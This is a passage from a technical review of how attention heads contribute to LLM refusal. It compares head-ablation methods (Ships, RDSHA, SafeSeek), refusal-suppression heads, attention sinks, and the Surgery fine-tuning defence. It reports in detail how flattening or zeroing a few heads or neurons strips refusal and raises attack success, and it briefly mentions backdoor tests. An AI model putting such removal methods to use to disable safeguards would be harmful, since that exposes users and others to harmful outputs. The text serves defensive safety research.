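Suppose pre-training produced A and D, and safety training produced B and C. If A is removed, B and C have nothing to read, so the model complies. If only B is removed, C adds 1.2 and the model still refuses.

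| Head | Active when the model refuses | Removing it stops refusal | Writes along r̂ | Changed by safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Only if B is missing | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No | No |

Removing one head at a time would identify only A, while looking for output along r̂ would identify only B.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-4B, a model that can either write out its reasoning before it answers or leave the reasoning section empty. When the model processed harmful requests, some heads attended strongly to the empty section, and the most influential of these were in the lower layers. Attention patterns alone are not enough to distinguish a head like A from one like D, so the team also removed the heads. This lowered a probe's estimate of refusal more than removing random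 heads did, which suggests that at least some of the heads contribute, although the evidence is a probe score and not the model's answers.

### Ships and Sahara

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score a head by how much the model's predictions change without it. For a harmful query q and a head h, their Safety Head Important Score (Ships) is

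Ships(q, h) = Σᵥ p(v | q) log [ p(v | q) / p₋ₕ(v | q) ]

Here p is the intact model's probability for each possible next token v, and p₋ₕ is the probability after ablating h. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the intact model opens its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, and ablation changes this to 60% and 40%. The Ships score is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.33. Ships measures change in any direction, so the score would be the same if the second word were "Sorry" instead of "Sure", even though every answer would still open as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that departing from them probably means moving towards compliance, and they check this by generating full answers from the ablated model.

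They ablate heads in two ways. One multiplies the value matrix V by a tiny number, bringing the head's output close to zero. The other multiplies Q or K by a tiny number, making the attention scores nearly equal, so that each token attends about equally to itself and every earlier token. In the "pick locks" example from the background section, this flattening would change the attention weights from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to a third each, and the head's contribution from (0.58, 1.07) to (1.37, 1.67), which is nearly twice as large. Flattening therefore replaces a selective average with an indiscriminate one rather than silencing the head. If the head mostly attends to an uninformative first token, flattening can add a lot of new information to its output.

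Flattening the top-scoring head for each query raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful queries that the model answered) from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2. The Llama-2-7B-Chat prompts used a bare query-and-answer layout. With Llama 2's official template and system prompt, flattening the head raised the rate from zero to more than 30%, still a large effect for one head out of 1,024. A list of refusal phrases determined which outputs counted as answers, with extra filters for repetitive and very short outputs.

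To find heads that matter across many queries, Zhou and colleagues use a second version of Ships. They stack the top layer's hidden states for all the harmful queries into a matrix and extract its main patterns of variation by singular value decomposition. They do this once for the intact model and once with the head ablated. If U and U₋ₕ hold the leading patterns in the two cases, the score adds up the angles between them:

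Ships(Q, h) = Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Uᵀ U₋ₕ)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that a pattern survived the ablation unchanged, and 90° means that it disappeared.

Their search algorithm, Sahara, uses this score to build groups of heads. It first picks the head with the highest score, then adds whichever remaining head gives the highest score in combination with it, and continues up to a group of about five. Because it adds one head at a time, it can miss two heads that compensate for each other, since neither may score highly alone.

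Flattening one head chosen in this way raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 0.63 on one set of harmful queries and 0.58 on another. With three heads the increases were 0.72 and 0.68, and with five they fell to 0.66 and 0.63. Flattening more heads often made the model produce nonsense, which the team counted as failed attacks. The team also flattened each of the 1,024 heads separately and found that most made no difference to safety and that the most important one was in layer 2.

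When Zhou and colleagues scaled the output down instead, the average increase in attack success over groups of one to five heads was only 0.02 on one set and 0.00 on the other, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for flattening. They conclude that safety heads work by extracting crucial information from the input, which flattening prevents. But scaling the output to zero also removes that information, so attack success should have risen there too if the model needed it. They suggest that redundant parameters made up for the loss. Another possibility is that flattening does its damage partly through what it adds.

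Mostly different heads scored highly under the two kinds of ablation, which complicates the comparison. The gap was also less consistent in Vicuna, where scaling did about as much damage as flattening on one of the two query sets. Still, the main result for Llama-2 depends heavily on how the researchers switched the head off.

### RDSHA

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, look at what a head writes. (This is a different team from the one that wrote the survey of harmful fine-tuning.) Their method, refusal direction-guided safety head ablation (RDSHA), takes each head's output O at the last token of a harmful prompt, after the head's output matrix, and projects it on the refusal direction r:

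s = |O · r| / ‖r‖

With r = (3, 4), which has length 5, head B's output of (0.9, 1.2) gives s = 7.5/5 = 1.5. Head A's output gives zero, although the model cannot refuse without A, because RDSHA measures only a head's direct contribution, not effects that pass through later heads.

Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that wrote (−0.9, −1.2) would also score 1.5, even though it makes refusal less likely. If RDSHA removed such a head along with the others, its removal would make the model slightly more likely to refuse, so the method may understate the combined effect of the refusal-promoting heads.

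For each prompt, Huang and colleagues rank all the heads, set the outputs of the top n to zero and use a safety classifier to assess the answer. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on 50 harmful prompts, and found that removing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In their example for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the intact model refuses a request but answers it in detail after they remove 50 of its 1,024 heads. They remove 40 heads in the Llama-2 example and 20 in the Qwen-7B example.

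The team describes this as safety resting on a few heads, and uses it to motivate attention-head dropout, which switches heads off at random during safety training. But 50 heads is about 5% of the model's total, and the paper doesn't compare removing them with removing 50 random ones, so it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from removing these particular heads rather than from removing so many.

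RDSHA also ranks the heads separately for each prompt, whereas a defender protecting specific heads would need a fixed list. The rankings do overlap a lot. In Llama-2, several heads in layers 12 and 16 were among the top 50 for every prompt.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) deals with some of these problems by averaging each head's projection over many prompts, then ablating or patching the top five heads and comparing the result with that for random heads. However, the outcome it measures is the change in projection on the refusal direction. Removing the heads that write most along a direction will almost inevitably reduce the projection on it, so a reduction is little evidence that the model would stop refusing.

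### SafeSeek

Ships and RDSHA score heads individually, and both ignore the MLP layers. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, search for a whole circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. They attach a mask to each unit u of the model:

mᵤ = sigmoid(zᵤ)

The model multiplies the unit's output by 1 if mᵤ is above a threshold such as 0.5 and by 0 otherwise. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers zᵤ. Rounding to 0 or 1 has no useful slope, so the method uses the rounded mask to run the model and the slope of the unrounded one to update it. The general objective is

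minimise D(p_full ‖ p_masked) + λ Σᵤ mᵤ

where D is the same divergence as in Ships. The first term keeps the masked model's behaviour close to the full model's, and the second removes as many units as possible.

For refusal, Yu and colleagues train two masks together. One keeps a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests by itself. The other keeps nearly the whole model but should leave it willing to answer them. A penalty discourages overlap between the two. They trained the masks on 100 examples and then measured attack success on similar prompts and on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

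| Units removed | Attack success, similar prompts | Attack success, AgentHarm | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

Removing heads alone was the least effective option and reduced general knowledge the most, even though it removed 91 of the 1,024 heads. Removing about one neuron in 300 was far more effective. Attention may still matter, because SafeSeek counts any single output of a weight matrix as a neuron, and the neurons-only search covered the attention layers as well as the MLPs. It is more likely that a whole head is too coarse a unit, since one head may do several jobs and removing it to stop one of them disrupts the others.

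SafeSeek's search is a kind of training, because it adjusts its masks until the remaining model answers harmful requests. It could therefore find units whose removal produces compliance for reasons that have little to do with how the intact model refuses.

The two masks also selected different sets of heads and neurons. The small circuit that refuses by itself has 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, which is far fewer heads but more neurons than the set whose removal breaks refusal. Its attack success rate was zero, but a model stripped of about 99% of its heads and neurons could also score zero without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

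### Heads that suppress refusal

Some attention heads suppress refusal, and removing them makes a model safer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found such heads in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a hidden state and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

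To find the heads behind the drop, they passed each head's output at that point through the probe by itself:

s = w · Δh + b

Here Δh is what the head adds to the hidden state, and w and b are the probe's learned weights. Unlike RDSHA, this score keeps its sign. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative effects, and Yin and colleagues call them refusal-suppression heads.

They then set the outputs of these heads to zero and rescaled the result to keep the model stable. Before ablation, two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to about 32% of the prompts in one benchmark and to 19% and 38% in another. Ablation at the 3% threshold brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. It is unclear from the paper whether the threshold means 3% of all heads or 3% of those already identified as suppressing refusal.

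The probe may partly detect harmfulness rather than refusal, because all its training examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and all its examples of compliance came from harmless ones. Its high scores during the reasoning could therefore mean that the model had recognised a harmful request, not that it was about to refuse. The drop in harmful answers after ablation does not depend on how the probe's scores are interpreted.

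A head may also suppress refusal as a side effect of another function. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which models refuse less often when told to reply with a single letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the ten heads that most favoured the correct letter lowered that letter's probability from about 0.77 to about 0.64, and the model began to refuse again. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, the correct letter's probability was more robust and refusal returned less. These heads seem to promote an answer that competes with refusal, so whether they count as suppressing refusal depends on the prompt.

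### Why the ablation results conflict

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found no single attention head whose removal reduced refusal in a small model. This appears to contradict the finding that ablating one head can raise attack success on Llama-2 from 4% to 64%. Refusal may be more concentrated in some models than in others, but Zhou and colleagues found a similarly large difference in results within a single model when they changed the ablation method. When they scaled down the output of the top head from the dataset-wide ranking, attack success changed by only 0.01 in either direction.

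Most of the results are consistent with each other if refusal is redundant, with many heads each contributing a little. Suppose ten heads each add 0.5 to the log-odds that an answer opens with a refusal. With all ten, the log-odds are 5 and the probability of refusal is 99.3%. Removing one head lowers the probability to 98.9%, a change that a test on 100 prompts would probably miss. Removing five lowers it to 92%, and removing all ten lowers it to 50%. A search that removes one head at a time could therefore easily find nothing, even though removing enough heads together makes refusals much less likely.

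Results from zeroing heads' outputs roughly fit that pattern. Removing one head from the dataset-wide ranking had almost no effect in Llama-2, while removing dozens had a large effect in the RDSHA and SafeSeek experiments. Removing three heads chosen separately for each query had an intermediate effect, raising Llama-2's attack success by 0.32 and 0.41 on the two query sets. The large effect of flattening a single head is the exception, and the material that flattening adds could help explain it.

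Self-repair can also hide a head's role. In a redundant model, the other heads behave as before and their combined contribution is still enough. In self-repair, another component changes its output in response to the removal, as head C does when B is missing. Yin and colleagues name this as a limit of ablation. A head may contribute to the intact model's behaviour even if removing it has no visible effect. To detect self-repair, a researcher could remove a head and measure whether later components write more along the refusal direction than before. The experiments with Ships and RDSHA did not include this check.

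Large ablations have the opposite problem, because they can change the harmful score by breaking the model. Huang and colleagues stopped at 200 heads because outputs around that point became very short or incoherent. In Qwen-7B, the degradation started earlier. The share of its answers that opened with a vague apology for not understanding the request was 0% with 50 heads removed, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A classifier would probably rate those answers as harmless, so the model would look safer when it had only become less able to interpret requests.

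In an extreme case from *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues ran a test on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) without the rounding method for their masks, and the attack success rate fell to zero. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, also fell to zero, and MMLU accuracy dropped to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. They rightly treat the low attack success rate as a sign that the model had collapsed.

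The same concern applies to refusal-suppression heads, where a lower harmful score is the desired result. Yin and colleagues limited their ablations to avoid collapse, but they report general benchmark results for models they repaired by fine-tuning, not for the ablated ones. Without scores for the ablated models, it is hard to tell how much ability they lost along with their harmful answers.

The selection rule also affects where the important heads appear to be. The most important head for Ships is in layer 2 of Llama-2, while RDSHA mostly selects heads in the middle and upper layers of the same model. Both results could be right, although Huang and colleagues present this as a disagreement with earlier work. Ships measures the whole effect of removing a head, which for an early head like A includes the disruption to everything that depends on it. Projection on the refusal direction gives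 higher scores to heads like B, which write the result after the model has detected the harm. A claim that safety heads are early or late is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were selected.

### Heads that matter and heads that learn harm

Most of these measures are used to find heads that help a model refuse, in a model that no customer has fine-tuned. A defender against harmful fine-tuning needs to know which heads change during the attack in a way that makes the model comply, and these may not be the same heads that help it refuse.

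Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that a head can matter for refusal even if safety training didn't change it. They replaced only the attention weights of the aligned Llama 2 chat model with those of the base model. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model, even though ablating a single safety head could seriously damage safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna, which share that base model but had different later training, also shared many of their top ten safety heads. They conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pre-training, which fits the evidence that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

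Later training can still undo refusal by changing the attention weights, as Cao's adapters often did. An aligned model works well enough with the base model's attention weights, but it may not work as well with the weights that fine-tuning produces.

A search for important heads could miss the heads that cause the damage. For example, the made-up model could have another head, E, that writes nothing while the model is aligned. Harmful fine-tuning could then train E to write (−1.2, −1.6), which has a component of −2 along r̂. Head B would still add 1.5, bringing the total to −0.5, and head C would then add 1.2 in response. The total would be 0.7, below the threshold of 1, so the model would comply even though heads A, B and C work exactly as before. No ablation of the aligned model could have identified E, because E had no output to remove. A defence that froze the important heads or layers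 would still have let fine-tuning change E.

To find a head like E, a researcher has to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One way is to apply the patching test from the background section to a single head's weights. The reverse test copies the head from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one and checks whether the model starts to comply. Because of redundancy and self-repair, both tests would need to be run on groups of heads as well as single ones.

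Yan and colleagues come closer to this than the other studies, but they studied neurons rather than heads. They identified neurons that mattered for safety and found that fine-tuning on mathematics changed their activity more than that of control neurons. These changes came from benign data and do not show which heads would learn from harmful examples. Sink divergence, the statistic Surgery uses, compares a head's attention on harmful answers with its attention on refusals. By itself it is therefore correlational and could give a high score to a head like D.

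## Attention sinks and sink divergence

Sink divergence is based on the attention sink, which is usually the first token of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

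### Why heads attend to a meaningless token

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful. If the head spread its attention evenly, it would add a mixture of irrelevant values to the hidden state. It can avoid this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token works well because every later token can attend to it.

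In the "pick locks" example from the background section, the start marker's value was (0.1, 0), much smaller than the other two. If the head gave the marker 98% of its attention and the other tokens 1% each, it would add only (0.14, 0.05) to the hidden state. If it divided its attention equally among the three tokens, it would add (1.37, 1.67). Researchers call the first case a no-op because the head barely changes the hidden state.

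A head can therefore switch on and off by moving its attention away from the sink and back. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two examples that other researchers found. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on code, but on Wikipedia text it attends almost entirely to the first token.

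Other work traces how the sink forms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps at around layer 2, where the length of that token's hidden-state vector also increases sharply. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three components that produce the sink in GPT-2: a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened the sink, removed it or moved it to another token.

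Another explanation is that sinks prevent tokens from becoming too similar. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and many layers of mixing could blur the differences between them. Attending to a nearly empty token limits the mixing. However, *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) points out that this argument does not rule out other sparse patterns, such as diagonal attention, in which each token attends to itself. Diagonal attention is common in pretrained transformers, so a head that attends little to the sink is not necessarily gathering information from other tokens.

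Some sinks may be useful. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes no-op sinks, which add little to the tokens that attend to them, from broadcast sinks, which hold information that a head copies to many other tokens. The two kinds have the same pattern of attention weights but different value vectors. The team found both in DINOv2-G, an image model. The no-op sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The broadcast sinks, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them.

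They also tested the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks by changing the values. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero had little effect on the model's final representations, but giving it an ordinary value was disruptive. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the representations. These results come from image models, where every token can attend to every other, so they do not establish how common broadcast sinks are in language models. But they show that attention weights, the only input to sink divergence, cannot be used on their own to determine what a sink does.

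### A proof that some tasks need a sink

Ran-Milo's proof concerns a simple artificial task. Each sequence starts with a marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token except the marker carries random content. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it has to output zero.

For a model with a single softmax attention layer, the theorem states that solving this task almost perfectly requires a sink. Choose any small numbers ε and δ. There is then an error threshold such that every model whose worst-case error is below it satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

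aᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε at every non-trigger position i

where aᵢ₁ is the attention that token i gives to the start marker.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that an accurate model gives a substantial share of its attention to ordinary tokens when there is no trigger. The model's output at those positions must still be close to zero, so its value matrix has to map those tokens to vectors close to zero. But at the trigger, the model has to output an average that depends on the content of the same tokens, which the value matrix has erased. The model can therefore meet both requirements only by attending to the start marker whenever it has to output zero.

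The theorem assumes that the random content comes from a continuous distribution with bounded density, and that the model is accurate even on the worst possible input, not just on average. The result for models with several layers guarantees only that, with high probability, some layer gives nearly all its attention to the start marker at some non-trigger position. When Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head had no sink while others had clear ones.

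The requirement comes from softmax, not the task. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, where the weights can all be zero. This model solves the task exactly and gives the start marker no attention. The necessity result extends to other attention functions if the total weight always stays above some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases the weight on an existing one.

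This does not show that refusing harmful requests requires a sink, because no one has shown that refusal has the structure of the trigger task. The result is still relevant to a defence that alters attention to the sink. Ran-Milo warns that a model penalised for attending to the start marker might create an equivalent sink at another position, head or layer. This warning applies only partly to Surgery, which penalises a difference between two sink values rather than the sink itself.

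### Sink token, sink value and sink divergence

Liu and colleagues define sink divergence in three steps. Let X be a text of T tokens, made up of a prompt and an answer. Let Aₕⱼᵢ(X) be the attention that token i gives to token j in head h. The sink token k is the one that receives the most attention from all other tokens, added up over all heads:

k = the j that maximises Σₕ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Aₕⱼᵢ(X)

The sink value αₕ is the average attention that the other tokens give to k in head h:

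αₕ(X) = (1 / (T − 1)) Σᵢ≠ₖ Aₕₖᵢ(X)

All heads share the same sink token, but each has its own sink value, between 0 and 1. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, the first head of layer 32 has a high sink value and the first head of layer 1 has a low one.

Sink divergence is the difference between a head's sink values on two datasets:

dₕ = αₕ(X_m) − αₕ(X_r)

X_m contains harmful prompts with harmful answers, and X_r contains the same prompts with refusals. A positive dₕ means that the head attends to the sink more on harmful answers than on refusals.

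The table below gives made-up attention weights for two heads, F and G. The prompt is "pick locks", the harmful answer begins "Sure use a wrench", and the refusal begins "I cannot". The sink is the start marker.

| Token attending to the start marker | Head F | Head G |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "pick", "locks" | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| Harmful answer: "Sure", "use", "a", "wrench" | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
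| Refusal: "I", "cannot" | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 |

For head F, the weights on the harmful text add up to 4.8 over six tokens, so its sink value is 0.80. On the refusal text they add up to 2.2 over four tokens, giving 0.55. Its sink divergence is therefore 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25. Head G has sink values of 2.4/6 = 0.40 and 2.8/4 = 0.70, so its sink divergence is −0.30.

If these are no-op sinks, head F does less on the harmful answer than on the refusal, and head G does more. It is therefore somewhat surprising that Liu and colleagues associate positive values with heads that learn harmful behaviour. The definition does not support that association, so it needs separate evidence.

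One of their comparisons suggests that sink divergence is a poor guide to how much a head contributes. For each head, they also computed the average size of its activations on harmful answers minus the average size on refusals. If more attention to the sink always meant a smaller output, the two statistics would have opposite signs in nearly every head. The signs differed in 508 heads, about half the total, which is roughly what we would expect if the statistics were unrelated. Some of these heads may have values so close to zero that their signs are mostly noise, but the result does not fit the simple view that dₕ measures how active a head is.

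### The effect of answer length

Both sides use the same prompts. Prompt tokens cannot attend to the answer, so they give the sink exactly the same attention whichever answer follows, and any divergence must come from the answers.

But the answers differ in length as well as content, because refusals tend to be short. In one example from Liu and colleagues' paper, the model trained with Surgery gives an 18-word refusal when asked how to crack a game, while the undefended model gives a harmful answer of 59 words. These outputs come from tuned models, not from the examples used to compute dₕ, but the contrast is typical. Liu and colleagues describe no control for length, which can change dₕ in two ways even if the content has no effect on a head.

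The sink value averages over prompt and answer tokens together, so the prompt counts for less when the answer is longer. In the example above, the two prompt tokens gave the sink an average weight of 0.7 in head F. If another head had the same prompt weights but every answer token, harmful or not, gave the sink a weight of 0.4, its sink value would be 0.50 on the longer harmful text and 0.55 on the refusal, so dₕ would be −0.05. If every answer token gave the sink 0.9 instead, the sink values would be 0.83 and 0.80, and dₕ would be +0.03.

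In general, let the prompt have P tokens after the sink, with an average sink attention of p, and let every answer token give the sink the same attention u. With n_m tokens in the harmful answer and n_r in the refusal,

dₕ = (p − u) · P · [1/(P + n_m) − 1/(P + n_r)]

The bracket is negative whenever the harmful answer is longer. The sink divergence is then positive if u is greater than p and negative if u is less than p, even though the head treats both answers identically.

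Attention to the sink can also change as a text grows, because later tokens can attend to more tokens. Rizwan and colleagues note that a model that attended evenly to a text of T tokens would give the first token about 1/T of its attention. For example, if a head always spreads its attention evenly, the token at position i gives the sink exactly 1/i. With a prompt of 10 tokens including the start marker, a refusal of 10 tokens and a harmful answer of 40, the head's sink values are 0.137 on the refusal and 0.071 on the harmful text. Its sink divergence is therefore −0.065, even though it does not respond to content. Text length would not affect a head that gave the sink a steady 90%.

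A researcher could check for these effects by cutting both answers to the same number of tokens and averaging over answer tokens only. If most heads kept the same sign, length would not be a serious problem. The researcher could also compute the same statistic on long and short answers to harmless questions. The length probe in Cao's study served a similar purpose. Answers of matched length would still differ in style, since refusals are more formulaic than most harmful answers.

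### More than one sink

Gemma2-9B-Instruct has two sink tokens, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but their definition selects only one. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the first sink and 0.3 to the second on harmful answers, and the reverse on refusals. Its total attention to sinks is 0.8 in both cases, but dₕ is +0.2 if the formula selects the first sink and −0.2 if it selects the second. The selected token could also change from one text to another, in which case dₕ would compare attention to two different tokens.

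Adding up the attention to all sink tokens would fix this. One definition in Su and colleagues' survey allows for several sinks, because it counts any token whose total attention exceeds a large multiple of the average. With such a threshold, a text can also have no sink, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula always selects a token, however little attention it receives.

Fine-tuning can also weaken sinks for reasons unrelated to safety. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) studied language models trained further to process images. Models that kept their sinks lost at most 5.4 percentage points on an instruction-following test, while those whose sinks collapsed lost at least 7.9. The Qwen3 models, which normalise the queries and keys within each head, kept their sinks better than Qwen2.5, which does not. Llama 3 also lacks this normalisation.

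Training on text alone damaged these abilities much less and changed the query and key matrices less. The customer data in Surgery's experiments is all text, so it may disturb sinks only slightly. Still, a change in sink divergence during fine-tuning may not reflect a change in how a head treats harmful content. A control run on benign data would show how much sink divergence changes without harmful data.

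### Models with weak sinks or none

Surgery's experiments used Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all of which have strong enough attention sinks for sink divergence to be meaningful. In several newer open models, heads can contribute nothing without relying on a sink.

One method is gated attention. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which each head's output is multiplied by a gate that depends on the current hidden state x:

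gₕ(x) = sigmoid(x · wₕ)

where wₕ is a learned vector. A gate near zero silences the head wherever its attention goes. The attention weights still sum to one, because the gate acts after the softmax. In the 15-billion-parameter model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, gates specific to each head reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1%. Why this works is less certain than the no-op account implies, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) calls the usual explanation "largely phenomenological". Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in models with about a million parameters, so it may depend on scale.

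Other designs change the softmax itself. Softpick replaces it with a function that can return weights of exactly zero. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the exponentials but adds a learned number z′ₕ for each head to the denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) + exp(z′ₕ)]

The scores in the "pick locks" example were 2, 0 and 1. With z′ₕ = 4, the weights fall from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to 0.11, 0.02 and 0.04. The remaining 0.83 goes to the learned term, which has no value vector and so adds nothing to the output. Ran-Milo's theorem does not apply to this kind of attention because the token weights can sum to nearly zero.

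Some current open models use gates, and others use learned terms. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as using sinks, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, as having 16 layers of gated attention. Qwen3.8's other 48 layers use linear attention, which replaces the list of attention weights with a running summary of fixed size. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) describes a similar mix in Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 24 gated layers and 69 linear ones. Ordinary attention is still in use. Two models from November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have attention weights in every layer, and only one of them uses gates.

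Sink divergence has no direct equivalent in a linear layer, because there are no softmax weights to average. This excludes about three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. dₕ can be computed in their gated layers, but if the average sink value is around 0.05, the differences will usually be small. The gate now determines whether a head is active, and dₕ does not measure it. Any attention that still goes to a sink may also have a different purpose. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, gating eliminated the detectable no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

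A learned term causes a different problem, because it lets a head switch off without attending to any token. DeepSeek-V4 poses another problem because it compresses blocks of tokens into single entries, so its heads do not always attend to individual tokens.

A better statistic for these models would directly measure how far each head is switched off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) comes close to this by treating one minus the sink weight as a head's implicit gate. It takes the sink weight from the first token in ordinary models and from the learned term in models that have one. For Qwen3-Next, it uses the actual gate values. Instead of using dₕ, a defender could compare these values between harmful answers and refusals. But the paper used them to study how unevenly models rely on their heads, not to study safety, and Liu and colleagues did not test Surgery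 on any model with gates or learned sink terms.

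## Penalising sink divergence during fine-tuning

In the models that Liu and colleagues tested, attention weights come from an ordinary softmax, so gradient descent can change a head's sink divergence just as it can change the probability of a token. Surgery makes use of this by adding a penalty to the loss for the customer's task:

minimise f(w) + λ · (1/|H|) · Σₕ ReLU(dₕ)

Here w is the model's weights, f(w) is the cross-entropy loss on the customer's data, and |H| is the number of attention heads. ReLU(dₕ) equals dₕ if the head's sink divergence is positive and zero otherwise. λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to f(w).

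The penalty covers only positive values because Liu and colleagues think heads with positive sink divergence are the ones that learn harmful patterns. The defence could work even if they are wrong.

### One training step

The provider needs three batches of data for each step: the customer's examples, its own harmful prompts with harmful answers, and the same prompts with refusals. A step then goes as follows:

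1. Run the model on ten of the customer's examples and compute f(w). With a harmful ratio of 0.1, one of the ten is harmful on average.
2. Run the model on the harmful pairs and average each head's attention to the sink token. This gives αₕ(X_m).
3. Do the same with the refusals to get αₕ(X_r).
4. Subtract to get dₕ for every head, replace negative values with zero, average over the heads, multiply by λ and add the result to f(w).
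5. Update all the weights to lower the total.

With 1,000 customer examples and five epochs, a run has 500 steps.

The provider uses its harmful answers and refusals only to measure attention. Unlike ordinary safety training, the objective does not directly make refusals more probable or harmful answers less probable.

The gradient that the optimiser follows is

∇f(w) + (λ/|H|) · Σ [∇αₕ(X_m) − ∇αₕ(X_r)]

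where the sum includes only heads with dₕ above zero. With the 1,024 heads of Llama3-8B-Instruct, λ = 300 gives each of these heads a weight of about 0.29. If 500 heads had a sink divergence of just 0.02, the penalty would be 2.9, probably more than the loss on the task. The penalty may therefore dominate early in training and fade as heads become negative.

A head below zero gets no push at all. The table shows a made-up model with four heads, including F and G from the earlier example, before and after some training:

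| Head | dₕ before | ReLU before | dₕ after | ReLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +0.25 | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| G | −0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Third head | +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Fourth head | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | −0.0025 | 0.075 | +0.0225 | 0.0525 |

With λ = 10, the penalty falls from 0.75 to 0.525, even though the average sink divergence rises. Most of that rise comes from head G, which moved 0.20 in the supposedly harmful direction without increasing the penalty. The fourth head moved by only 0.02, but it crossed zero, so the next step will push it back.

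In practice the boundary is less sharp, because the provider estimates dₕ from a small batch. Suppose a head's true dₕ is −0.01, but half the batches give +0.02 and the other half −0.04. The penalty then pushes dₕ down on half the steps and never up, so heads with dₕ near zero tend to end up somewhat below zero.

The optimiser can lower dₕ by reducing the sink value on the harmful answer or raising it on the refusal. Head F had sink values of 0.80 on the harmful answer and 0.55 on the refusal, so reducing the first to 0.55 or raising the second to 0.80 would remove the penalty. If the sink is a no-op, the first change makes the head more active on harmful answers and the second makes it less active on refusals, and neither seems likely to protect the model.

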